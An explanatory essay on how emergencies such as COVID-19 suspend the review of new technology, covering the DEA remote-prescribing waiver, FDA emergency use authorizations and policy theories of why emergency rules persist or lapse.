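# How emergencies suspend review of new technology, and what happens to the technology afterwards

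## What normal review does and what an emergency suspends

Hospitals, courts, armies and regulators usually adopt new technology slowly because approval, purchasing or legal review comes first. In an emergency, a government can suspend part of that review and allow the technology into use under looser rules. Some of those rules become permanent after the emergency ends.

In the United States, a 2008 federal law normally barred doctors from prescribing a controlled drug, such as an opioid painkiller, to an online patient they had never examined in person. Congress named the law after Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of the opioid Vicodin. He had bought it from an online pharmacy on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him (Drug Enforcement Administration [DEA], *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations*, 2026). In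 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the DEA, which enforces the law, let doctors prescribe these drugs without that examination. The DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later extended the waiver four times, the last time to the end of 2026 (DEA and HHS 2025). In December 2026, the DEA announced a permanent system to replace it (DEA 2026).

### Five kinds of friction

Institutional friction refers to the approvals, tests, purchasing rules and legal checks that slow an institution's adoption of a technology. Many of these steps, like the examination rule, began as a response to a particular harm, though some are wasteful, as the word "friction" suggests. Each has its own purpose and drawbacks.

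Product approval is the most familiar kind of review. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a medicine or medical device before the maker may sell it, to catch products that did well in the maker's own tests but would fail on patients. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that failed in this way. The software company Epic built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of the inputs in training had been whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model was partly detecting a diagnosis a physician had already made.

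Delay also means that patients go without systems that work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years before widespread use. Regulatory approval takes up only part of that time, and fitting the system into clinical work and training physicians take up the rest.

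Payment and licensing rules determine who may provide a service and whether anyone will pay for it. They exist to keep out unqualified and dishonest providers, but when they are strict, the burden falls mainly on people who cannot easily reach an approved one. DEA says those who rely on remote prescribing include rural patients, the elderly and people with limited mobility. Waiving one of these rules does not waive the others. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had paid for many remote consultations under emergency rules that lapsed during the US government shutdown of autumn 2025. TechTarget's *Telehealth prescribing flexibility extended through 2026* cites the lapse as a warning about temporary policies. DEA's waiver was still in force, so a doctor could lawfully prescribe by video in a consultation that Medicare might not pay for.

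Under public purchasing rules, an agency typically has to publish what it needs, invite competing offers and justify the price, which makes it harder for officials to favour a friend, overpay or buy equipment that does not work. The procedure can take months or years, and in a war the equipment may be out of date before the contract is signed. American federal law normally requires open competition but makes an exception for unusual and compelling urgency.

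Some uses of technology, such as a wiretap or a trial held by video, need the consent of a judge or a legislature. This requirement is meant to keep the body that wants the tool from making the decision itself, and to give the people affected a chance to contest it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) includes a legal practitioner's account of losing that chance. Courts used to hear from probation officers and other experts on whether a defendant was likely to reoffend, and the defence lawyer could cross-examine them. Now the lawyer may face a computer-generated score, with no way to cross-examine it. Delay in this area can mean that evidence is lost or that people wait for a hearing, sometimes in jail.

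Professional custom can delay the use of a new tool even when no statute requires a delay. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals do or do not consult AI tools that their organisations already provide. Physicians are used to discussing hard cases with colleagues, and several interviewees distrusted tools that return one recommendation and cannot discuss it. One legal expert said that colleagues now found it "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for their work. Eight interviewees in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) described similar inertia. The study attributes it to slow governance, uneven technical skill and the memory of earlier digital failures, and treats it as a form of risk management. Such customs can catch errors that rule-makers did not foresee, but they can also leave a good tool unused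 for years. Both studies are small (Yu and colleagues spoke to only two people in law), and they record the reasons professionals give without measuring how much delay each reason causes.

No official can suspend a custom by decree, although customs do shift with use. A clinician told Yu and colleagues that doctors were warming to AI tools, and that some were trying a language model their hospital had recently introduced. Governments can formally suspend the other kinds of friction, and they do so in several ways. They may remove a step, as the DEA did with the examination. They may keep the step but accept weaker evidence, or let a more junior official decide. They may also move the check to a later date. In American foreign-intelligence surveillance, for example, the Attorney General can authorise an emergency wiretap first and apply to the court within seven days. A late check is much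 stronger than none, provided that somebody can still stop the use when it fails the check.

### Whether slow adoption protects people

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how much safety this friction provides. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People have that influence partly through explicit means, such as votes and consumer choices, and partly because firms need workers and states need officials, soldiers and taxpayers, so both have to take some account of what those people want. Each function that passes to AI weakens this dependence a little, though handing it over may look reasonable to whoever does it. Firms and governments expect to fall behind their rivals if they hold back, and regulation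 tends to arrive after deployment. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, since economic power shapes politics and culture.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption is too slow for this kind of alarm, at least where mistakes can do serious harm. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and adoption, which has its own speed. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most ran on simple statistical models that are decades old. Electricity likewise did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but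 for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, but the argument does not depend on them. They expect slow adoption to remain the norm in high-stakes work mainly because it is necessary for safety, and because regulators such as the FDA enforce safety requirements.

Their evidence supports their argument less than they acknowledge, because Epic's sepsis tool was already in hospitals when it failed, so friction had not kept it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds large differences in adoption between sectors. Programmers took up AI coding assistants widely within one to four years of release, while experts expect self-driving vehicles still to be in limited use in 2030. According to the report, researchers disagree about whether such gaps will close quickly once organisations see gains from AI, or whether organisations and regulators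 need years to adapt regardless of technical progress.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to Kulveit and colleagues. Their account, he argues, includes only feedback that strengthens the trend, and depicts a society that becomes powerless without resisting. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and more recent bargaining and strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects adoption to run at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions differ. Yet one of his examples is a reason not to rely on time to correct mistakes. The American Civil War and the Union's victory, he writes, sped the spread of one railway gauge until it displaced more than twenty others and became the peacetime standard.

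Both replies to Kulveit and colleagues depend on having time for regulators to write rules or for opponents to organise, and an emergency can take much of that time away. When DEA proposed its permanent system for remote prescribing in January 2025, it received 6,475 public comments and changed the plan in response. The March 2020 waiver had no such consultation. In 2024, still under temporary rules, doctors issued more than 7 million remote prescriptions for controlled drugs without a prior in-person visit, according to federal data reported by TechTarget. Permanent rules did follow, but almost seven years after the practice began.

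That supports both sides, and the slow-adoption reply could still be right in two ways. First, legal friction is only part of the delay. An order can waive an examination or a tender overnight, but it cannot retrain a hospital's staff or reorganise a court. If those are the real limits, a crisis will speed up only what people were nearly ready to use. Second, the suspended review may return before much depends on its absence, and past emergencies can help show whether it does. They are weaker evidence about AI itself, because in most of them a person still made the decision using a new tool. A doctor on a video call, for example, still chose whether to prescribe. War also needs separate treatment, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument.

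### How an emergency adoption can end

An emergency adoption is any use of a technology that started under rules relaxed for an emergency. The table categorizes what may happen to that use later.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The permission ends on its own date or with the emergency, and use stops or returns to the old rules | A power to demand business records, which Congress gave the FBI after the attacks of 11 September 2001, expired in March 2020 when Congress did not renew it |
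| Withdrawal | An authority ends the use early because the technology failed, did harm or lost support | In June 2020 the FDA revoked its emergency authorization of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, less than three months after granting it |
| Serial extension | An authority renews a temporary permission repeatedly without deciding whether to keep it | DEA and HHS extended the controlled-drug waiver four times |
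| Conversion with added controls | The permission becomes ordinary law or approval, and new safeguards come with it | DEA will let doctors prescribe remotely if they hold a special registration, check prescription databases and keep fuller records |
| Conversion without added controls | The permission becomes ordinary law or approval on ordinary terms | In August 2021 the FDA gave the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine full approval under its usual standard |
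| Function creep | An authority uses data or a system for a purpose other than the original one | In January 2021 Singapore's government acknowledged that police could use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations |

A single measure can pass through several of these outcomes. The controlled-drug waiver went through serial extension before conversion, and the FBI's power was renewed before it lapsed, so how a measure is classified depends on the year. Function creep can accompany any of the others, because an agency may find a new use for data while the original permission is still temporary. Conversion can happen under the normal rules, as it did when the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine reached full approval by passing the review that the emergency had postponed.

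### Why famous cases mislead

The best-known emergency measures are a biased sample. A waiver that expires on schedule usually leads to no vote, lawsuit or study. Making a measure permanent requires a statute or a regulation, with hearings and a public record, and a measure that fails badly may lead to an inquiry. Someone who collects prominent cases will therefore find mostly measures that became permanent or failed badly, and could conclude that emergency measures tend to last even if nine in ten had ended on time.

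Ahmad (2021) makes such an inference in *Tech-Based States of Emergency*, a post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. She warns that crises set standards that can long outlive them, citing the surveillance and airport routines that followed 11 September 2001. People remember those changes because they lasted. Another case in her post fits the warning less well. Canadian provinces pressed the federal team behind the COVID Alert app to collect data that would help their contact tracers, but the team refused, partly because it thought people would be more willing to install an app that collected no data about them.

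Prominent cases can show how a temporary measure became permanent, and who decided it or failed to decide. To learn how often that happens, a researcher would need a list of emergency measures compiled before anyone knew which would last. The FDA publishes something close to this for emergency authorizations, listing those it has revoked as well as those still in force. Emergency purchases by hospitals and temporary orders by local courts are far harder to count because they are spread across thousands of institutions.

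## Why crises change rules and why the changes may last

Such counts are rare, so most expectations about emergency measures come from general theories of how governments change, which political scientists and economists developed mainly to explain laws and budgets. These theories lead to different expectations about reversion, meaning the return to the rules and working practices in place before the emergency.

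### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American federal policy on health and transport, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent "streams" of problems, solutions and politics. Officials attend to only a few of the many problems they could address. Specialists develop solutions, often for years before anyone asks for them. Politics shifts with elections, interest groups and the public mood. Policy changes markedly only when all three streams meet, a brief moment that Kingdon called a window of opportunity.

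Policymakers adopt ready-made solutions because their attention shifts to a new problem faster than anyone can design a solution for it. Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, prepare a proposal early and wait for a problem to attach it to. Officials who must act within days have even less time to design anything new. Companies faced the same constraint during the pandemic and mainly used technologies that they already had or could obtain quickly, according to research reviewed by Sass, Gubik and Túry (2025) in *Three Years Later*.

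Kingdon wrote about how policies are adopted, so his view of how they are reversed has to be inferred. Repealing a measure is also a policy change, so its opponents need a window too, at a time when attention has moved elsewhere. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. Whether a measure lasts would therefore depend heavily on what happens if nobody acts. A permanent law would tend to stay, but a measure that expires unless somebody renews it would tend to lapse, because its supporters are then the ones who need a window.

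The evidence for policy windows consists mostly of case studies. Cairney and Jones examined 41 articles, most of them from a list compiled by a leading proponent of the theory, and found that few engaged seriously with other policy theories. The concepts are also so loose that an analyst can find a window behind almost any change once it has happened. For example, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts a newly appointed judge, or an argument between parties, among the events that could set the politics stream moving.

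### Friction and bursts of change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, gave friction a larger role. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, officials can attend to only a few issues at once, so most policies barely change for years and a few then change abruptly. They were arguing against the view, dominant since the late 1950s, that policy changes in small steps. As Jones and Baumgartner (2005) describe that view, each year's budget starts from the last one and agencies share any increase fairly equally.

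Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compare this with earthquakes. Friction holds two tectonic plates in place while pressure builds, and when they finally slip, the stored pressure makes the movement violent even without a sudden extra push. They define institutional friction broadly, as every burden that procedures add to a collective decision, not just approvals and purchasing rules. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives an example of how heavy that burden can become. US regulators needed three years, in which they processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles. Caputo interprets recent Supreme Court rulings against federal agencies partly as a backlash against such accumulated complexity.

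Researchers test the theory on budgets by plotting how often each size of yearly percentage change occurs, across all spending categories and many years. If governments responded in proportion to thousands of independent problems, the plot should approach a normal bell curve. Real budgets have a taller peak and fatter tails, meaning more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would have. In a Danish example from Breunig (2006), the median change across programmes from 1985 to 1986 was 1.4%, but energy and environment lost more than 20% while foreign affairs and justice gained 13%.

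The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance:

k = E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Baumgartner and colleagues found kurtosis significantly above 3, the value for a normal curve, in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country it rose from the early stages of policymaking, where issues first reach the government, to the later ones, such as budgets, where decisions are harder to make. Institutions within one country face the same outside events, so the researchers attribute the rise to procedure.

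The fat tails are well established. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014), a conference paper, found them highly robust. Their exact form is less certain. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) fitted a power function, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. Jones later co-wrote a paper that warned about such fits, *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020). Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over how to measure the tails.

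On this theory, a burst of change ends in a new equilibrium, so an emergency rule should persist until the next burst rather than gradually reverting. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* reports a finding consistent with this, that increases are more punctuated than decreases in most of the systems it covers. But these plots cannot show whether changes were later reversed, because they discard the order of events. A budget that doubles and then halves adds two observations to the tails, with no sign that the second undid the first. The earthquake analogy also suits some emergencies better than others. A crisis may release pressure that advocates had built up over years, and the resulting change could well last. There is less reason to expect that when the crisis supplied all the pressure, as with apps that nobody had wanted before 2020.

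### Ratchets and displacement

The economist Robert Higgs made the ratchet effect well known with his book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He summarises the effect in *Government Growth*: government expands rapidly in wars and depressions, and much of the expansion disappears afterwards, but some remains. New powers stay in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and people who have lived through years of activist government come to accept it. Higgs's examples include New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, and the Employment Act of 1946, in which the federal government took on lasting responsibility for managing the economy.

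Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had proposed a related mechanism in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), which they called the displacement effect. Voters have a rough idea of how much tax is tolerable, and a war raises that amount. When the war ends, the government can keep taxes near the new level and spend the money on things it could not afford before. Total spending could stay high even if every wartime programme closed, so the effect alone does not predict whether a particular emergency measure survives.

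Higgs reprints long-run figures that allow a rough check. They show government spending as a percentage of GDP:

| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| Japan | 8.3 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 |

The British share doubled across the First World War and never fell back, as Peacock and Wiseman would expect. Sweden is harder to explain this way, because it stayed out of both wars and its share hardly moved between 1913 and 1920, yet by 1960 its share was within about a point of Britain's, and by 1980 it was far higher. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a critique that Econlib quotes, concludes from Sweden that most of the growth of government would probably have happened without war. Japan's share was lower in 1960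 than in 1937, although Japan was already fighting in China by the end of 1937. The wars seem to be a better explanation of when spending jumped in the countries that fought than of where it ended up.

American demobilisation after 1945 shows how much a government can shrink after a crisis. The federal government's historical budget tables show federal spending rising from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then falling below 12% by 1948. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million in two years. This is consistent with Higgs's argument, because he claims only that reversal is incomplete and distinguishes the size of government from its scope and its power to coerce. The legislature usually has to approve new money for spending to continue, whereas a legal power can remain in force without another vote. This suggests that emergency budgets and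 staff for a technology may shrink while the legal permission stays.

### A model with two thresholds

None of these theories specifies how harmful a technology must be before an institution gives it up, but economists have studied a similar question about firms. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose selling price varies randomly and which must pay once to enter a market and again to leave. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost. It leaves only when the price is below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between those two prices, an active firm stays in and an idle firm stays out. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and Dixit found it significant even when the firm's unrecoverable costs are small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) notes that real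 firms absorb operating losses for long periods before they quit.

A simplified version for emergency adoption needs two rules. An institution skips review when the cost of delay exceeds the expected harm that review would have prevented:

monthly benefit × months of review > expected harm prevented

Once the technology is in use, the institution removes it only when:

monthly harm > monthly benefit + monthly share of the removal cost

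The limit for a new product is lower, because the buyer still has to pay for it:

monthly harm > monthly benefit − monthly share of the purchase cost

Suppose a hospital is considering software to monitor patients at home. The numbers are invented, and harms and costs are measured in the same points. Review takes 12 months. The hospital sees a 30% chance that the software has a hidden flaw that would do 300 points of damage. Review would catch the flaw, so it prevents an expected 90 points of harm. Buying the software costs 60 points. Removing it later would cost 120, because the hospital would have to rehire staff and retrain nurses. Spread over five years, the purchase comes to 1 point a month and the removal to 2.

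| Phase | Monthly benefit | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 6 | A year's delay costs 72, less than 90 | Wait for review |
| During the crisis | 30 | A year's delay costs 360, more than 90 | Skip review and install |
| After the crisis | 6 | False alarms do 7 points of harm a month; the limit for a new product is 5, the limit for removal is 8 | Keep the software |

After the crisis, the hospital loses 1 point a month by keeping the software and would lose the equivalent of 2 points a month by removing it. It is therefore right to keep a product that it would now refuse to buy, and nobody has had to lobby for this. Of the three-point gap between the two limits, one point comes from purchase money the hospital can't recover and two come from its dependence on the software.

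Higher costs of installing or removing the software widen the gap between the conditions that justify adopting it and those that justify dropping it. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that this tends to hold under a broad class of assumptions about uncertainty. It also shows that longer-lasting shocks make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave. By analogy, hospital managers who think the epidemic is over for good will remove the software sooner than managers who expect another one. Low removal costs also help explain why some reversals are quick. When the FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, hospitals had no system to dismantle. A sunset clause, which Jacob Gersen examined in his work on temporary legislation, forces a new decision but does not change the cost of removal.

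The model's weakest assumption is that one organization bears all the losses. If patients suffer half the harm from false alarms and the hospital counts only its own half, the hospital won't act until the total harm exceeds 16 points a month.

### Learning or entrenchment

A technology may also stay because the crisis served as an unplanned trial and showed that the old rule was unnecessary. Suppose two years of use without a serious flaw led the hospital to cut its estimate of the harm prevented by review from 90 points to 40. A year's delay, at 72 points, would then do more harm than the review prevented, even in ordinary times, and the hospital would have good reason to drop the review for similar software. Alternatively, the technology may stay because it has become entrenched. In that case the estimate has not changed, but users now depend on the technology, and they and its suppliers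 defend it.

Institutions may keep using a technology after a crisis because they learned that it is useful or because it has become entrenched, so continued use alone does not show which explanation is right. An evaluation can distinguish between them if someone other than the supplier completes it before the permanent decision and states in advance which result would end the use. It must also estimate the benefit under ordinary conditions, since a product that was worth 30 points a month in an epidemic may be worth 6 afterwards. Institutions that did not adopt the technology during the crisis provide another test, because they have nothing to remove. If they start buying it under normal conditions, learning is the more likely explanation, whereas entrenchment is more likely if only the crisis adopters still use it.

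Which tools an institution kept and which it dropped can also help show whether it learned from the crisis. Sass and colleagues interviewed managers at 15 foreign-owned car-industry and electronics companies in Hungary during the pandemic, and returned to six of them in early 2024. All six still used online training. One car-industry company had kept online meetings, which cut its costs, but had sharply reduced home working, which mainly benefited employees. At another, the parent company still made decisions it had taken over from the Hungarian plant during the pandemic. This selectivity looks more like learning than inertia, though the managers learned what suited the company. The follow-up interviews were short and with the same managers, and the study did not measure the benefits independently.

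Habit can entrench a tool even where no supplier lobbies for it. Carugati, Mola and colleagues (2020), in *Exploitation and exploration of IT in times of pandemic*, studied how three European universities moved their teaching online. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who listed reasons why people in danger will not let go of their tools, including familiarity, identity and the example of colleagues. One firefighter, running for his life, took the time to lean his saw against a tree. These reasons slow the adoption of a new tool, but they can also keep it in use once people are used to it. That can happen quickly. Lecturers at the Danish university, who were free to choose their own software, converged on Zoom within about two weeks. Carugati and colleagues also take from chaos theory the prediction that a system never returns to its original state after a shock. Their article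 appeared in November 2020, too early to test this prediction, which would also be hard to refute because any lasting difference would satisfy it.

### When a crisis adds friction

A crisis can lead to more review of a technology if people blame the technology for it. The standard example is thalidomide, a sedative that was already on sale in Europe when the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960. Under the 1938 drug law, a company had to submit evidence of safety and could begin selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, considered the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In late 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, although the company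 had already distributed the drug to more than a thousand US doctors in what it called trials.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, chiefly over its prices, and his bill had stalled. It revived after newspapers reported Kelsey's role in July 1962. Congress dropped Kefauver's main proposals on prices and passed the rest, and President Kennedy signed the law that October. Companies now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and they could no longer sell a new drug simply because the FDA had let the deadline pass. The effectiveness requirement would not have kept thalidomide out, since the drug did work as a sedative. Kefauver's bill was the kind of ready-made solution Kingdon described, and it passed after the disaster provided a problem to attach it to.

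In terms of the two-threshold model, thalidomide raised legislators' estimate of the harm that review prevents. The harm from delay was harder to see, because patients who go without a drug rarely know they might have had it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the law and that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962.

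The effectiveness requirement is still in force more than sixty years later, and it too could have lasted through learning or entrenchment. Some evidence supports learning, though it came after the law passed. From 1966, the National Academy of Sciences conducted a review for the FDA of the drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984, the FDA had acted on more than 3,400 products and judged over a thousand of them ineffective.

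## Approval on weaker evidence: FDA emergency use authorizations

The effectiveness requirement that Congress passed after thalidomide has an exception for emergencies. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can grant an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits the use of an unapproved medical product or the unapproved use of an approved one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency granted EUAs for drugs, vaccines, tests and protective equipment, on evidence that ranged from data from a few dozen patients to very large trials.

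### The steps of section 564

Section 564, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code, lets officials set aside the usual requirement for FDA approval, clearance or licensing by taking three steps.

The first step is a determination that an emergency exists or that there is a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security can make it for a domestic attack, the Secretary of Defense for a military emergency, and the HHS Secretary for a public health emergency. A formal finding that some agent poses a "material threat" to the country also suffices. The HHS Secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations, and so takes both steps in a public health emergency. For COVID-19, the HHS Secretary made the determination on 4 February 2020 and followed it with four declarations, three for types of device and one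 for drugs and biological products, such as vaccines.

In the third step the FDA, using power delegated by the Secretary, decides on each product. It must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that no adequate approved alternative is available, and that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks. It must also find it "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective". Ordinary drug approval requires well-controlled studies, but Section 564 requires the FDA to consider them only "if available", so it can authorize a product without them. The section doesn't specify how likely the product must be to work, so a drug with a promising laboratory result and a vaccine with a completed trial can both qualify.

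The FDA also sets conditions on each authorization. As far as practicable, these must ensure that adverse events are reported and that doctors and patients are told that the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant risks are and how much about them is unknown. Patients must also be told, as far as practicable, that they can refuse it. The FDA can choose whether to require data on how well the product works. Section 564 does not treat emergency use as a clinical investigation, and thousands of patients could take an authorized drug without anyone learning whether it helps, unless researchers run a separate trial. The FDA can also waive rules on manufacturing quality.

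An authorization has no expiry date of its own. The FDA can revoke it if the emergency is over, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. The HHS Secretary can also terminate the declaration, which ends every authorization that depends on it. The Secretary must give companies enough advance notice to deal with their remaining stock. Patients already taking an unapproved product may continue if their doctor finds it necessary.

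Two provisions push the FDA and companies towards a decision, though neither sets a deadline. The agency must review authorizations periodically, and once one has lasted more than a year, the Secretary must explain to the company in writing the obstacles to ordinary approval. Section 564 also commits these decisions to "agency discretion", a phrase that generally keeps courts from reviewing them. Someone who thinks an authorization has outlived its purpose would therefore have little chance of ending it through a lawsuit.

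### Hydroxychloroquine

The Secretary issued the declaration for drugs on 27 March 2020. The next day, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and a related malaria drug, chloroquine, for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. The request came the same day from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS agency that helps develop and buy medical products for emergencies.

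The evidence for authorizing chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine to treat COVID-19 was thin. In its memorandum explaining the later revocation, the FDA (2020) listed laboratory experiments in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a nonrandomized French study of 20 patients. In the French study, the amount of virus fell over six days, and the FDA thought it reasonable to expect that such a fall would benefit patients. It also knew the drugs' side effects well from their approved uses. Doctors were already prescribing them widely for COVID-19, which made it hard to secure supplies for clinical trials and for patients who took them for other diseases. The FDA limited the authorization to patients who could not join a trial.

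Critics thought the decision was political because President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, according to Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). Rick Bright, who had led BARDA before his transfer to another agency, objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the imports, according to the Associated Press's *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

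The FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June 2020, after 79 days. By then, a randomized trial had compared 75 patients on hydroxychloroquine with 75 on standard care alone and found that the virus cleared at similar rates in both groups. A much larger randomized trial found no benefit for deaths, length of hospital stay or the need for mechanical ventilation. Doctors had also reported serious heart problems and several cases of methemoglobinemia, a disorder in which the blood carries too little oxygen. The trial evidence behind the revocation came from patients treated outside the authorization.

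One problem could be found without a trial. Laboratory studies had measured the drug concentration needed in the fluid around infected cells to inhibit the virus. The case for the drugs rested on comparing that concentration with the one in the lungs, where the drugs accumulate. The FDA's pharmacologists pointed out that the proper comparison was with free drug in the blood plasma, which is probably close to the level in the fluid around the body's own cells. On that basis, the authorized doses produced far too little free drug in the lungs to have an antiviral effect, and a dose high enough to have one would have been toxic. The pharmacologists reached this conclusion largely by rereading publications that the agency had relied on in March, and they submitted their review on 15 May, a month before the authorization ended. About seven weeks of ordinary scrutiny could therefore have exposed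 a central weakness before anyone received an authorized dose.

Even so, the reversal was quick, and the circumstances made it easier than most. The applicant, BARDA, was a government agency with no sales to protect, and it requested the revocation on the day the FDA granted it. Hydroxychloroquine also kept its ordinary approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. In *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020), the FDA told patients with those conditions to keep taking it as directed.

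### Antibody tests

The first COVID-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, faced even less review. On 16 March 2020, the FDA announced that it would not object if commercial manufacturers sold them after checking the tests' accuracy themselves and notifying the agency. The FDA did not have to find that a test "may be effective". The trade publication Fierce Biotech reported that 37 manufacturers had notified the agency of their plans within two weeks, and 164 had done so by the end of April.

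On 4 May, seven weeks after the first policy, the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply for an EUA within 10 business days and recommended minimum levels of accuracy, according to *FDA Updates Policy about Serology Tests for COVID-19* (2020), a notice to laboratories from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By then the FDA had individually authorized only 12 antibody tests and had more than 200 others to deal with, according to MLO's *FDA revises policy on COVID-19 serology tests*. On 21 May it began publishing the names of manufacturers whose tests it had removed from its list.

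By 1 February 2021, the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which allows officials to stop their products at the border. Jeffrey Shuren, head of the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, gave these figures in a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, which Precision Vaccinations reposted as *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. Some of the 225 were removed without being proven failures. *FDA names companies removed from antibody test list* (Mezher, 2020) describes a list that included manufacturers that had missed the deadline for an EUA request and others that had withdrawn voluntarily.

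When few people have had the disease, even a low error rate can make many of the positive results from a test like this false. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected, and that the test detects 90% of past infections but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who were never infected. It will correctly identify 45 people and wrongly identify about 48, so slightly more than half of the positive results will be false. Someone who returned to work because of a positive result might have gained no immunity.

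Even the government's own checks could not measure a test's accuracy precisely. The National Cancer Institute tested products on panels of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. At the usual 95% confidence level, a test that correctly classified all 80 negative samples could still have a false positive rate of nearly 4%. The panels could quickly identify a bad test, but they were too small to show that a test was accurate enough for mass screening.

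When the FDA tightened the policy, Shah and Shuren's *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* described every step in the agency's approach to testing as a careful balance of risks and benefits. In the later editorial, Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed". They also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, MedTech Dive reported. They concluded that the FDA should authorize tests before they reach the market, and proposed a system for evaluating them faster in the next emergency. According to CNN, they said the agency would not repeat the experiment.

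### Vaccines

The FDA authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later and Novavax's on 13 July 2022. It applied the same legal standard under which it had authorized hydroxychloroquine, but the evidence was much stronger. Pfizer and BioNTech had run a randomized trial with more than 40,000 participants. Full approval would mainly have required longer follow-up and a more complete review of manufacturing.

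An emergency authorization can remain in force after a product gains full approval. When the FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, the approval covered people aged 16 and over, and the EUA continued to cover younger people. Section 564 allows this because it covers unapproved uses of approved products. In 2026, the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid still had both an approval for certain adults and an EUA for adolescents.

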